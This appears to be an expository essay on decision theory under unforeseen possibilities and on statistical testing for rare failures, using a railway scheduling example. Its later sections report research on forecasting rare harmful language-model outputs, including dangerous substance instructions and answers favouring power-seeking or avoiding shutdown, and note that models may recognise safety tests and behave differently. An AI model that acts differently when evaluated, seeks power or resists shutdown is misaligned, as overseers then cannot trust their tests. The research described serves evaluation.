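For a full release, the gain of 10 has a grip of 10 and the loss of 20 has a grip of 20 × 0.6 = 12. For a trial, the gain has a grip of 4 and the loss 1.8. How much weight the designer gives to gains and losses depends on their taste for gambling. If both count equally, a full release scores −2 and a trial 2.2, so the designer should run the trial. A designer who cares half as much about losses as about gains would choose the full release, which would then score 4 against 3.1 for the trial.

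These sums may be more precise than the theory allows. In *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, Kwak describes potential surprise as an ordinal measure, which ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

The main advantage of Shackle's measure is how it treats a catch-all, which he called a "residual hypothesis". *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) traces the problem of catch-alls in risk analysis to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. They imagined a critic who would never trust any analysis because of the scenarios nobody had thought of. They suggested adding a category for those scenarios, but admitted that its probability was hard to know. Shackle called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that a residual solves the problem by itself.

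In Shackle's theory of potential surprise, the designer doesn't have to choose a probability for the catch-all "something else happens" and can call it perfectly possible without making anything else less possible. When somebody thinks of the mislabelling, it gets its own degree of potential surprise, and the other degrees can stay as they are. But choosing a utility is still difficult, because the catch-all has no gain or loss to put into the formula. It therefore cannot affect the choice until somebody describes what it contains.

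Shackle also emphasised decisions that change the situation in which they are made. The mislabelling is an example, because staff have no reason to do it until the company releases the program. Derbyshire's example is central banks, whose rules prompt financial firms to look for ways around them, which leads to more rules.

One objection to Shackle's theory is that it ignores too much. A release with ten ways of losing 20 gets the same score as a release with one, provided each is equally surprising. Another objection is that potential surprise is hard to measure, whereas bets give at least a rough test of someone's probabilities. Svetlova and van Elst note that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, warned that people's intuitions about degrees of possibility are "not very reliable". Others have since supplied axioms for a theory of choice based on degrees of possibility.

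Derbyshire defends the focus on single outcomes by arguing that an expected value is an average over endless similar events, while people facing a pandemic care about how many will die in that pandemic. This is a good argument against treating an average as a forecast, but a weaker one against Savage's theory, which is about single choices and does not need repetition. The objection about the ten ways of losing is serious for designers, because a large system can have many unlikely ways to fail that together make failure quite likely.

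### A lattice of state spaces

The 1998 theorem that standard state-space models preclude unawareness assumed a single list of states. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided it by using many lists, each with its own vocabulary. Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, sets out the structure and adds a theory of choice. For two questions, whether the program is slow and whether staff mislabel repairs, it looks like this:

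$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
 & \left\{\begin{array}{cc}\text{slow, mislabel} & \text{slow, honest}\\ \text{fast, mislabel} & \text{fast, honest}\end{array}\right\} & \\[2ex]
\swarrow & & \searrow \\[1ex]
\{\text{slow, fast}\} & & \{\text{mislabel, honest}\} \\[1ex]
\searrow & & \swarrow \\[1ex]
 & \{\text{neither question}\} &
\end{array}
$$

Mathematicians call an arrangement like this a *lattice*. Each arrow is a *projection*, which erases whatever the poorer space cannot express, so "slow, mislabel" becomes "slow" on the left. The event "the program is slow" consists of the state "slow" on the left and the two slow states at the top that project to it.

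A person's probabilities belong to one of these spaces, and the person is unaware of any event that can't be described in that space. A designer using the space on the left might give "fast" a probability of 2/3 and "slow" 1/3, but would have no probability at all for mislabelling. They would have none for honest labelling either, because thinking of one means thinking of the other.

This symmetry distinguishes unawareness from a probability of zero. Schipper imagines someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The first contract makes the buyer bear the cost, and the second makes the seller bear it. The third also makes the seller bear it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens. A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but should avoid the third, because they expect to have to pay extra. A buyer who has never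 thought of a lawsuit, and misses the clauses about it, would be indifferent between all three. But anyone who reads the clauses carefully becomes aware of the possibility, and Schipper acknowledges that this would make unawareness much harder to detect.

Schipper shows that a person can maximise expected utility at any level of the lattice. The railway designer does so with the three original columns and releases the program. The theory describes this mistake precisely but does not help the designer avoid it, because only someone with a richer space can see which question is missing. Svetlova and van Elst doubt that it is reasonable to assume the modeller has a complete view when nobody else does. For a new technology, people usually fill in the top of the lattice afterwards.

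### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose a colleague now mentions that staff might mislabel repairs. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010; theory published in final form in 2013) proposes a rule for what the designer should believe next.

States can be built out of acts and consequences, with each state specifying what every act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence adds new states, making 3<sup>2</sup> = 9. Discovering a third act instead, with still only two consequences, splits each of the original states in two, making 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. Philosophers call the first kind of change *expansion* and the second *refinement*.

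People can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence they already knew about separately. When the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not think one could lead to the other. Karni and Vierø treat such a link as a state that had a probability of zero and now needs a positive one, which Bayes' rule cannot provide.

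In all three cases, their rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If *P* is the probability before the discovery and *P*<sup>+</sup> the probability after it, then for any two old states *s* and *t* that had positive probabilities,

$$\frac{P^{+}(s)}{P^{+}(t)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}$$

After a refinement, *P*<sup>+</sup>(*s*) is the total for all the new states into which *s* has split. If the designer gives the mislabelling a probability of 0.2, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before:

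| | Works as intended | Works slowly | Misses urgent repairs | Staff mislabel repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | not conceived |
| **After** | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

"Works as intended" is still twice as likely as "works slowly". The expected utility of a full release falls from 4.6 to −2.32 and that of a trial from 2.4 to 1.12, so the trial is now the best choice. The rule is Bayes' rule in reverse. If the company later makes mislabelling impossible, Bayes' rule divides the probabilities of the old possibilities by 0.8, which restores the original figures.

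Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume that people rank gambles with known odds the same way before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change how people compare two acts that differ only in the old states. A designer who satisfies these assumptions, along with the usual ones for expected utility, must keep the ratios fixed.

The theory does not determine the 0.2. In this example, a full release remains the best choice if the probability of mislabelling is below about 8%, and a trial is best from there up to 37.5%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine a person's original probabilities either. That is true, but their rule only fixes the probabilities of the old possibilities relative to one another, and this decision depends on the probability of the new one relative to all of them. *Reverse Bayesianism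 and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) also allows for discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

### When the new idea is evidence about the old ones

Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no general rule of this kind can be right, and gives two examples. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to it being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

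If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2, these are the sensible results:

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before, in both examples** | 0.5 | 0.5 | not conceived |
| **After, for the singer** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **After, for the coin** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two examples have the same structure, but the ratio in the first two columns should stay fixed for the singer and change for the coin. A rule that uses only the old probabilities cannot give both answers. It also fails if someone applies it to both "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing". The two statements started out equally likely, so they must stay equally likely, which leaves zero probability that the other tenant is the singer.

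Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, finding another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to a large shared house, but it would astonish you in a small flat where you had often stayed with two close friends. Mahtani does not claim this for possibilities that involve radically new concepts.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise a different objection, that a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner tells you that she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities has changed. Steele and Stefánsson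 also give the example of physicists who heard about special relativity and changed their relative confidence in claims about the speed of light that they already understood.

The same could happen at the railway. If staff are likely to work around the program, it may not suit the depots, so "works slowly" should become more likely compared with "works as intended". The designer might then move to 0.36, 0.36, 0.08 and 0.20 instead of 0.48, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.20.

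A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the ratios fixed, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step is hard to explain, because no new evidence arrives between the two. Another defence is that "they are having an affair" is no longer the same claim once the person has thought of the party. But if every new idea changes the meaning of the old claims, the rule has nothing left to apply to. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right in the restricted setting that Karni and Vierø use.

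*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also divides the change into two stages, but at a different point. People first revise their view of which possibilities there are and how they relate, and only then extend their beliefs to the new ones. On this view, Mahtani's examples show that the first stage needs its own theory. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson) argues that orthodox Bayesianism can already handle new awareness by treating it as an improved ability to tell possibilities apart. The designer's list would then already have covered the mislabelling, perhaps under "misses urgent repairs". But then the payoff of −20 in that column was wrong, for the same reason that no single payoff was right for the investor who had not thought about a revolution in Haiti.

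The philosopher Pettigrew finds that arguments which all support the same rule for learning from evidence support several different rules for awareness growth, the discovery of new possibilities. The dispute over these rules may matter less to a designer than to a philosopher. Either way, the designer has to ask whether the new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Keeping the ratios between their probabilities fixed is a reasonable default only if it doesn't.

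*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) shows that even a small doubt about one's original probabilities can make the rule fail. Someone might be 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and act on whichever view they are most confident in. When they become aware of a new question, the first view might split into ten versions with 9% each, while the second has only one version with 10%. They would then switch to the second view, although nothing they have learned supports it.

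Schipper suggests that such a switch might be appropriate after discoveries that shake a person's whole outlook. In this example, though, the switch results from how the 90% happens to be divided. Acting on a weighted average of all eleven versions would avoid it.

### Expecting to be surprised

In the theories described so far, the designer reacts to a new possibility only after somebody mentions it. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who know that they may be unaware of something. They added a consequence that the person cannot describe, whose utility reflects the person's feelings about the unknown, such as fear or excitement.

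Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply this idea to beliefs about cause and effect. Their agent estimates how likely each act is to produce a result that none of its current beliefs can explain. Leaving out the value of later choices, their formula becomes

$$V(a) = \xi(a)\,v^{*} + \bigl(1 - \xi(a)\bigr)\,EU(a)$$

where ξ(*a*) is the estimated chance that act *a* will lead to a surprise, *v*\* is the agent's best guess at the value of being surprised, and *EU*(*a*) is the act's ordinary expected utility. Suppose the railway designer puts the chance of a surprise at 0.2 for a full release, 0.1 for a trial and 0 for holding back. With *v*\* = −20, a full release is worth −0.32 and a trial 0.16, so the trial wins. A full release would be best if *v*\* were above −15.2, and holding back would be best if it were below −21.6.

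This improves on a simple catch-all, because some acts expose the company to more surprises than others, and a designer may have good reasons for thinking so. A program running at every depot deals with more people and more kinds of repair than one running at a single depot. But *v*\* is as hard to choose as the utility of "something else happens", and the model uses the same *v*\* for every act, even though a surprise at one depot would usually do less damage than the same surprise at all of them.

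Halpern and colleagues also model what happens after a surprise. In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. Many of the snakes escape, and the cobra population grows. The governor had expected the bounty to improve his payoff from −2 to −1, but it falls to −5. His initial beliefs gave this result a probability of zero, so the model includes a second set for him to use if the first fails. These represent how he would react, and he need not be conscious of them beforehand.

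Some mistaken beliefs never lead to a surprise. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. Every sunrise is consistent with this belief, and the tribe will never skip the ritual to test it.

Other mistakes can keep a person switching between options forever. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between left and right and considers only two theories. The first says that right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and the second swaps these rates. In fact, both pay off 50% of the time. After choosing right for long enough, the person sees the 50% rate that the second theory predicts and switches to left. Left also pays off 50% of the time, as the first theory predicts, so the person eventually switches back. Any single result is possible under both theories, so the person never has to look for a third.

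Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, uses a decision tree, a diagram of choices and the events that may follow them. The tree can grow in ways that nobody can describe beforehand, so the model does not assume that anyone could list all the possibilities, even in outline. Hammond compares the decision-maker to a chess player, who can look only a certain number of moves ahead and then has to judge how good each position is. After every decision, the person drops the branches that are no longer possible, adds any they have since thought of, and chooses again.

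The railway designer could use this approach to credit the trial for leaving the company free to change course. If that freedom seems worth 2.5 on top of the foreseen payoffs, the trial is worth 4.9, slightly more than the 4.6 for a full release. But the 2.5 is hard to justify. A chess program can improve its estimates by playing millions of games to the end, while the designer has no comparable record of releases.

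### Learning agents in unknown states

A practical version of the problem arises in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning system often keeps a table of values, which are estimates of the future reward from each known state. If an action leads to a state missing from the table, the system has no value to use.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, give each newly discovered state the average value of the states already known:

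$$V(s_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i)$$

The agent then corrects this value through experience. The learning method works only if the agent's initial estimates are too high rather than too low, because an agent that underestimates good states would avoid them without ever trying them. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland" condition, which says that, with high probability, no unknown state is really worth more than the average known one. Their example is a spacecraft that leaves its home planet to explore.

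Under this condition, they prove a limit on the agent's total *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. For long runs, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. With 100 times as many attempts, the limit on total regret is about 10 times as high, so the limit on average regret per attempt falls to about a tenth.

Applied to the railway, this rule would value a full release with mislabelling at (10 + 2 − 20)/3, or about −2.7, when the real figure is −30. If mislabelling has a probability of 0.2, a full release would still score higher than a trial, at about 3.1 against 2.1. The homeland condition holds here, since −30 is below the average, but it does not limit the damage from the first encounter. The agent in the proof returns to its starting point after every attempt, so it can recover from many bad ones, whereas a company that releases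 a program at every depot may not get a second attempt.

### Deciding from past cases

In 1995 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published *case-based decision theory*, which does not use states or probabilities at all. A person remembers past problems, what somebody did about each one, and how it turned out. They judge an act by adding up the results it had before, with more weight on problems that resemble the present one:

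$$U(a) = \sum_{\text{past cases of } a} \text{similarity} \times \text{utility of the result}$$

Suppose the railway company remembers three earlier programs:

| Past case | Similarity | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabling program, released everywhere | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Ticket-pricing program, released everywhere | 0.5 | −10 | −5.0 |
| Stock-control program, tried at one depot | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

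A full release scores 1.4, a trial 1.8, and an act that nobody has tried 0, so the company would run a trial. It would not need a list of what might go wrong, because the bad result for the ticket-pricing program counts against a full release whatever caused it. After a surprise, the company adds another case. If a full release with mislabelling had a value of −30, that case would add −27 to the score of a full release for a later program with a similarity of 0.9.

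The theory depends on similarities that somebody has to choose. A new technology may have no close precedents, and two programs that seem alike can differ in the one respect that matters. The sum also favours acts that people have tried often, since ten mediocre results can outweigh one excellent one. Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a version that uses averages rather than sums. In this example, it gives a full release a score of about 1.1 and a trial a score of 3.

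### Looking for a choice that holds up

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision-making* for long-term policy. It is for people who have models of the future but cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts test a proposed plan in a large number of scenarios, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, change it to cope with them, and repeat. They often compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff any plan could have achieved in it.

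| | Works as intended | Works slowly | Misses urgent repairs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release everywhere** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Trial at one depot** | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Hold back** | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

A designer who wants to keep the largest regret small will choose the trial. Adding a scenario for mislabelling raises the largest regret for a full release to 30, but leaves it at 6 for the trial and 10 for the third option. The trial is still the best choice, and the designer has not had to assign any probabilities.

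The method needs scenarios, and a computer that runs thousands of them varies only the factors that somebody put into the model. It can find dangerous combinations of known factors, so it is good at revealing consequences that nobody had computed. But it cannot reveal the mislabelling if the model has no variable for what the staff do, however many scenarios it runs.

### Before and after the surprise

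With the numbers used here, the theories give this advice:

| Theory | Before anyone thinks of mislabelling | After somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Release everywhere | Needs new probabilities but has no rule for them |
| Least favourable probabilities | Run a trial | Needs a new range but has no rule for it |
| Potential surprise, with gains and losses equal | Run a trial | Keep the old degrees of disbelief and add one for mislabelling |
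| Lattice of state spaces | Release everywhere | Move to a richer space and choose again |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Release everywhere | Scale down the old probabilities; run a trial if mislabelling gets 0.2 |
| Halpern and colleagues, with *v*\* = −20 | Run a trial | Switch to the beliefs held in reserve |
| Hammond, with 2.5 for flexibility | Run a trial | Add the new branch and choose again |
| Zhu and colleagues | Release everywhere | Give the new state an average value and correct it by experience |
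| Case-based decision theory | Run a trial | Add the result to memory once it is known |
| Robust decision-making, using regret | Run a trial | Add a scenario; the trial is still best |

The theories that recommend a trial from the start do so for different reasons, and none of them identifies the mislabelling. Potential surprise and robust decision-making give more weight to the large loss the designer already knew about. Halpern and colleagues' formula and Hammond's trees account for unforeseen events directly, but only through numbers the designer has to guess. Reverse Bayesianism gives the most exact instructions for revising beliefs, but it applies only after somebody has had the new idea.

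The case for a trial also depends on the surprise doing less harm at one depot than at all of them. If a single mislabelled repair led to a fatal crash, the loss from the trial might also be 30. With a 0.2 probability of mislabelling, the trial's expected utility would then be −4.08, and holding the program back would be the best choice.

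## What testing shows about behaviour that has not yet appeared

Suppose the railway company runs its trial at one depot, and the program schedules 300 repairs without a mistake. The company still has to decide how much to trust the program with the next 300 repairs, or with every repair in the country.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the program gets a repair wrong. If *p* is the same for every repair, and no result affects another, the probability of *n* repairs without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A mistake rate of 5% would make 300 clean repairs almost impossible, so the designer can reject it. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

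$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 repairs without a mistake, for example, the designer can be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues reported keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. At the same confidence level, a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of just under 5%.

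The 1% is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, but it is usually a poor estimate of the actual rate. If the depot's human schedulers get 0.5% of repairs wrong, a manager who treats 1% as the program's likely rate may reject a program that is better than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing decisions on cautious figures can backfire in this way, and recommends a prior that reflects everything already known. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures to count. Someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now expect a rate of 1/302, or 0.33%, while another common prior for expressing ignorance gives about half that.

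A failure rate that seems tiny in a test can still mean many failures if people use the system a billion times:

| Tests without a failure | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in a thousand | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A developer would need about 58 billion failure-free tests to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is at most 5%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that language models already receive billions of queries a day.

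### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and treated every possible rate as equally plausible beforehand, which gives

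$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For the observer to expect a 50% chance of it lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

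An observer can draw a strong conclusion from a short test only if they already held a strong opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. That person had already put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long NASA would need to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. Reliably distinguishing the system from one ten times as likely to fail would require three failures, which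 would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

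Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers also could not confirm independence at the level an airliner needs, since they would have to wait centuries for the joint failures.

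Faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then concerns the simulator and the software that judges the results. They also deny having set a fixed limit on how dependable anyone can show a system to be. The amount of evidence engineers can collect depends on the system, and a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are easier to assess than air traffic control. In their 1993 paper, they considered other evidence, such as proofs and a developer's record with similar programs. They concluded that even all the evidence together would fall short of what some real systems require, and they held the same view in 2011.

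### Right once, or right every time

Many AI benchmarks ask each question only once, so they miss a lot about how a model behaves. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

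Suppose a model always gets three of a family's four questions right, and gets the fourth right on five of six attempts. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the fourth question, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so the model's score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every answer, the family scores would have been about 70% and 23%. They were higher because wrong answers cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A developer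 therefore cannot work out from the single-try score alone how often a model will be right 16 times in a row.

The clusters are also hard to predict. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Testing only those three would have given little warning of the failure. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, which the models did poorly on. Testers who focus on tasks they would find hard themselves may therefore miss the models' failures.

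Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, so their error rates do not apply to everyday use. They also had each person answer a question only once, so they did not measure how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

### Forecasting failures from harmless answers

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts will usually look safe on a single attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such rare failures by extrapolating to more uses of the same model, rather than to larger models as forecasts of ability do.

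The *elicitation probability* of a behaviour is the chance that a particular query produces it. A developer can often calculate this without waiting for the behaviour to occur. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in a harmful answer gives the probability of the whole answer, even if it is one in a million.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. It is a forecast of how dangerous the worst of *n* queries will be. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law:

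$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and then extend the curve. With invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it should do so again with each further tenfold increase:

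| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tried this on simulated attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

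Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can help a developer tell whether a risk is nearer one in 50 or one in a million. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model varied standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points on questions where the small test had found no instructions that made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

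Many queries can together carry a high risk of a harmful answer, even when no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousand times beyond the size of their test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extending the curve to a million times the size of the test. They expect the curve to hold that far but have not checked. They also had to specify the behaviour before they could calculate its probability.

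### Sampling where the failures are

Later researchers have tried to measure rare failures more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as hopeless for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The usual alternative is *importance sampling*, in which researchers make the failure more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give that answer, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples.

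*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for the inputs on which failures cluster. About 82% of one small model's failures on a type of school mathematics problem occurred when the question contained a particular number. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make forecasts of their worst failures more accurate, rather than to make those failures rarer.

OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of past conversations and had a new model write the next reply. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and that its forecasts of how often a misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and sometimes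 by as much as a factor of ten. According to AlgeriaTech, the method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it could miss behaviour that would occur thousands of times in a billion messages.

### Estimating the chance of something new

These methods mostly estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur. A different method estimates the chance of meeting a new kind. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software, traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on breaking the Enigma codes. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

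$$P(\text{next is a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of observations and *N*<sub>1</sub> the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose the railway company simulates 10,000 repairs and records 120 failures:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Urgent repair scheduled late | 52 |
| Same repair listed twice | 31 |
| Crew sent without the right tools | 18 |
| Repair missing from the list | 9 |
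| Finished repair still on the list | 4 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Of the 120 recorded failures, six were each the only one of their kind. Each of those six would have been a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 119, so the next failure has about a 6/120, or 5%, chance of being a new kind.

If the company treats a successful repair as one more kind of outcome, the same count can be used to estimate the chance that the next repair will fail in a new way. That chance is 6/10,000, or about one in 1,700, and it should fall as testing continues and fewer kinds of failure remain to be found. Because the estimate is based on a count of only six, the true chance could easily be half or double.

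Testers can use the method even when nothing has gone wrong. They might count each route through a program's code as a kind. An error would then be a new kind, so the estimated chance of a new kind is also an upper limit on the chance of an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains.

Unlike Schipper's formula for the chance of novelty, the Good–Turing estimate doesn't require the tester to specify how much novelty they expected. But it depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If the company put its six unusual failures together under "other", no kind of failure would have a count of one, and the estimate would fall from 5% to zero. If it recorded late repairs separately for each type of train, the estimate might rise.

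### When the tests mislead

These calculations assume that the tests resemble one another and the later use. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,869 steps and stops on the next. A tester who had watched those steps and treated each as an independent trial would have been 95% confident that the chance of its stopping on the next step was below about one in 16 million. A developer who runs 100 prompts 10,000 times each has a million results but only 100 prompts. If failures depend on the prompt, a test with no failures shows only that fewer than about 3% of prompts cause them.

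Behaviour in use can also differ from behaviour in testing. Railway staff have no reason to mislabel repairs in a simulation, so simulating more repairs would not reveal the mislabelling. Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing in the test environment but kept reproducing elsewhere. Williams and colleagues warn that AI models can generally recognise ordinary safety evaluations as tests, so they may also behave differently during them. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, but past conversations cannot include uses that people have not yet invented.

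Systems and users also change. When programmers fix a fault, they may introduce another, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in the repaired program requires a new run without failures. Attackers study a model and adapt their queries to it, which Jones and colleagues left out of their forecasts.

Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record of *n* tests gives the limit

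$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

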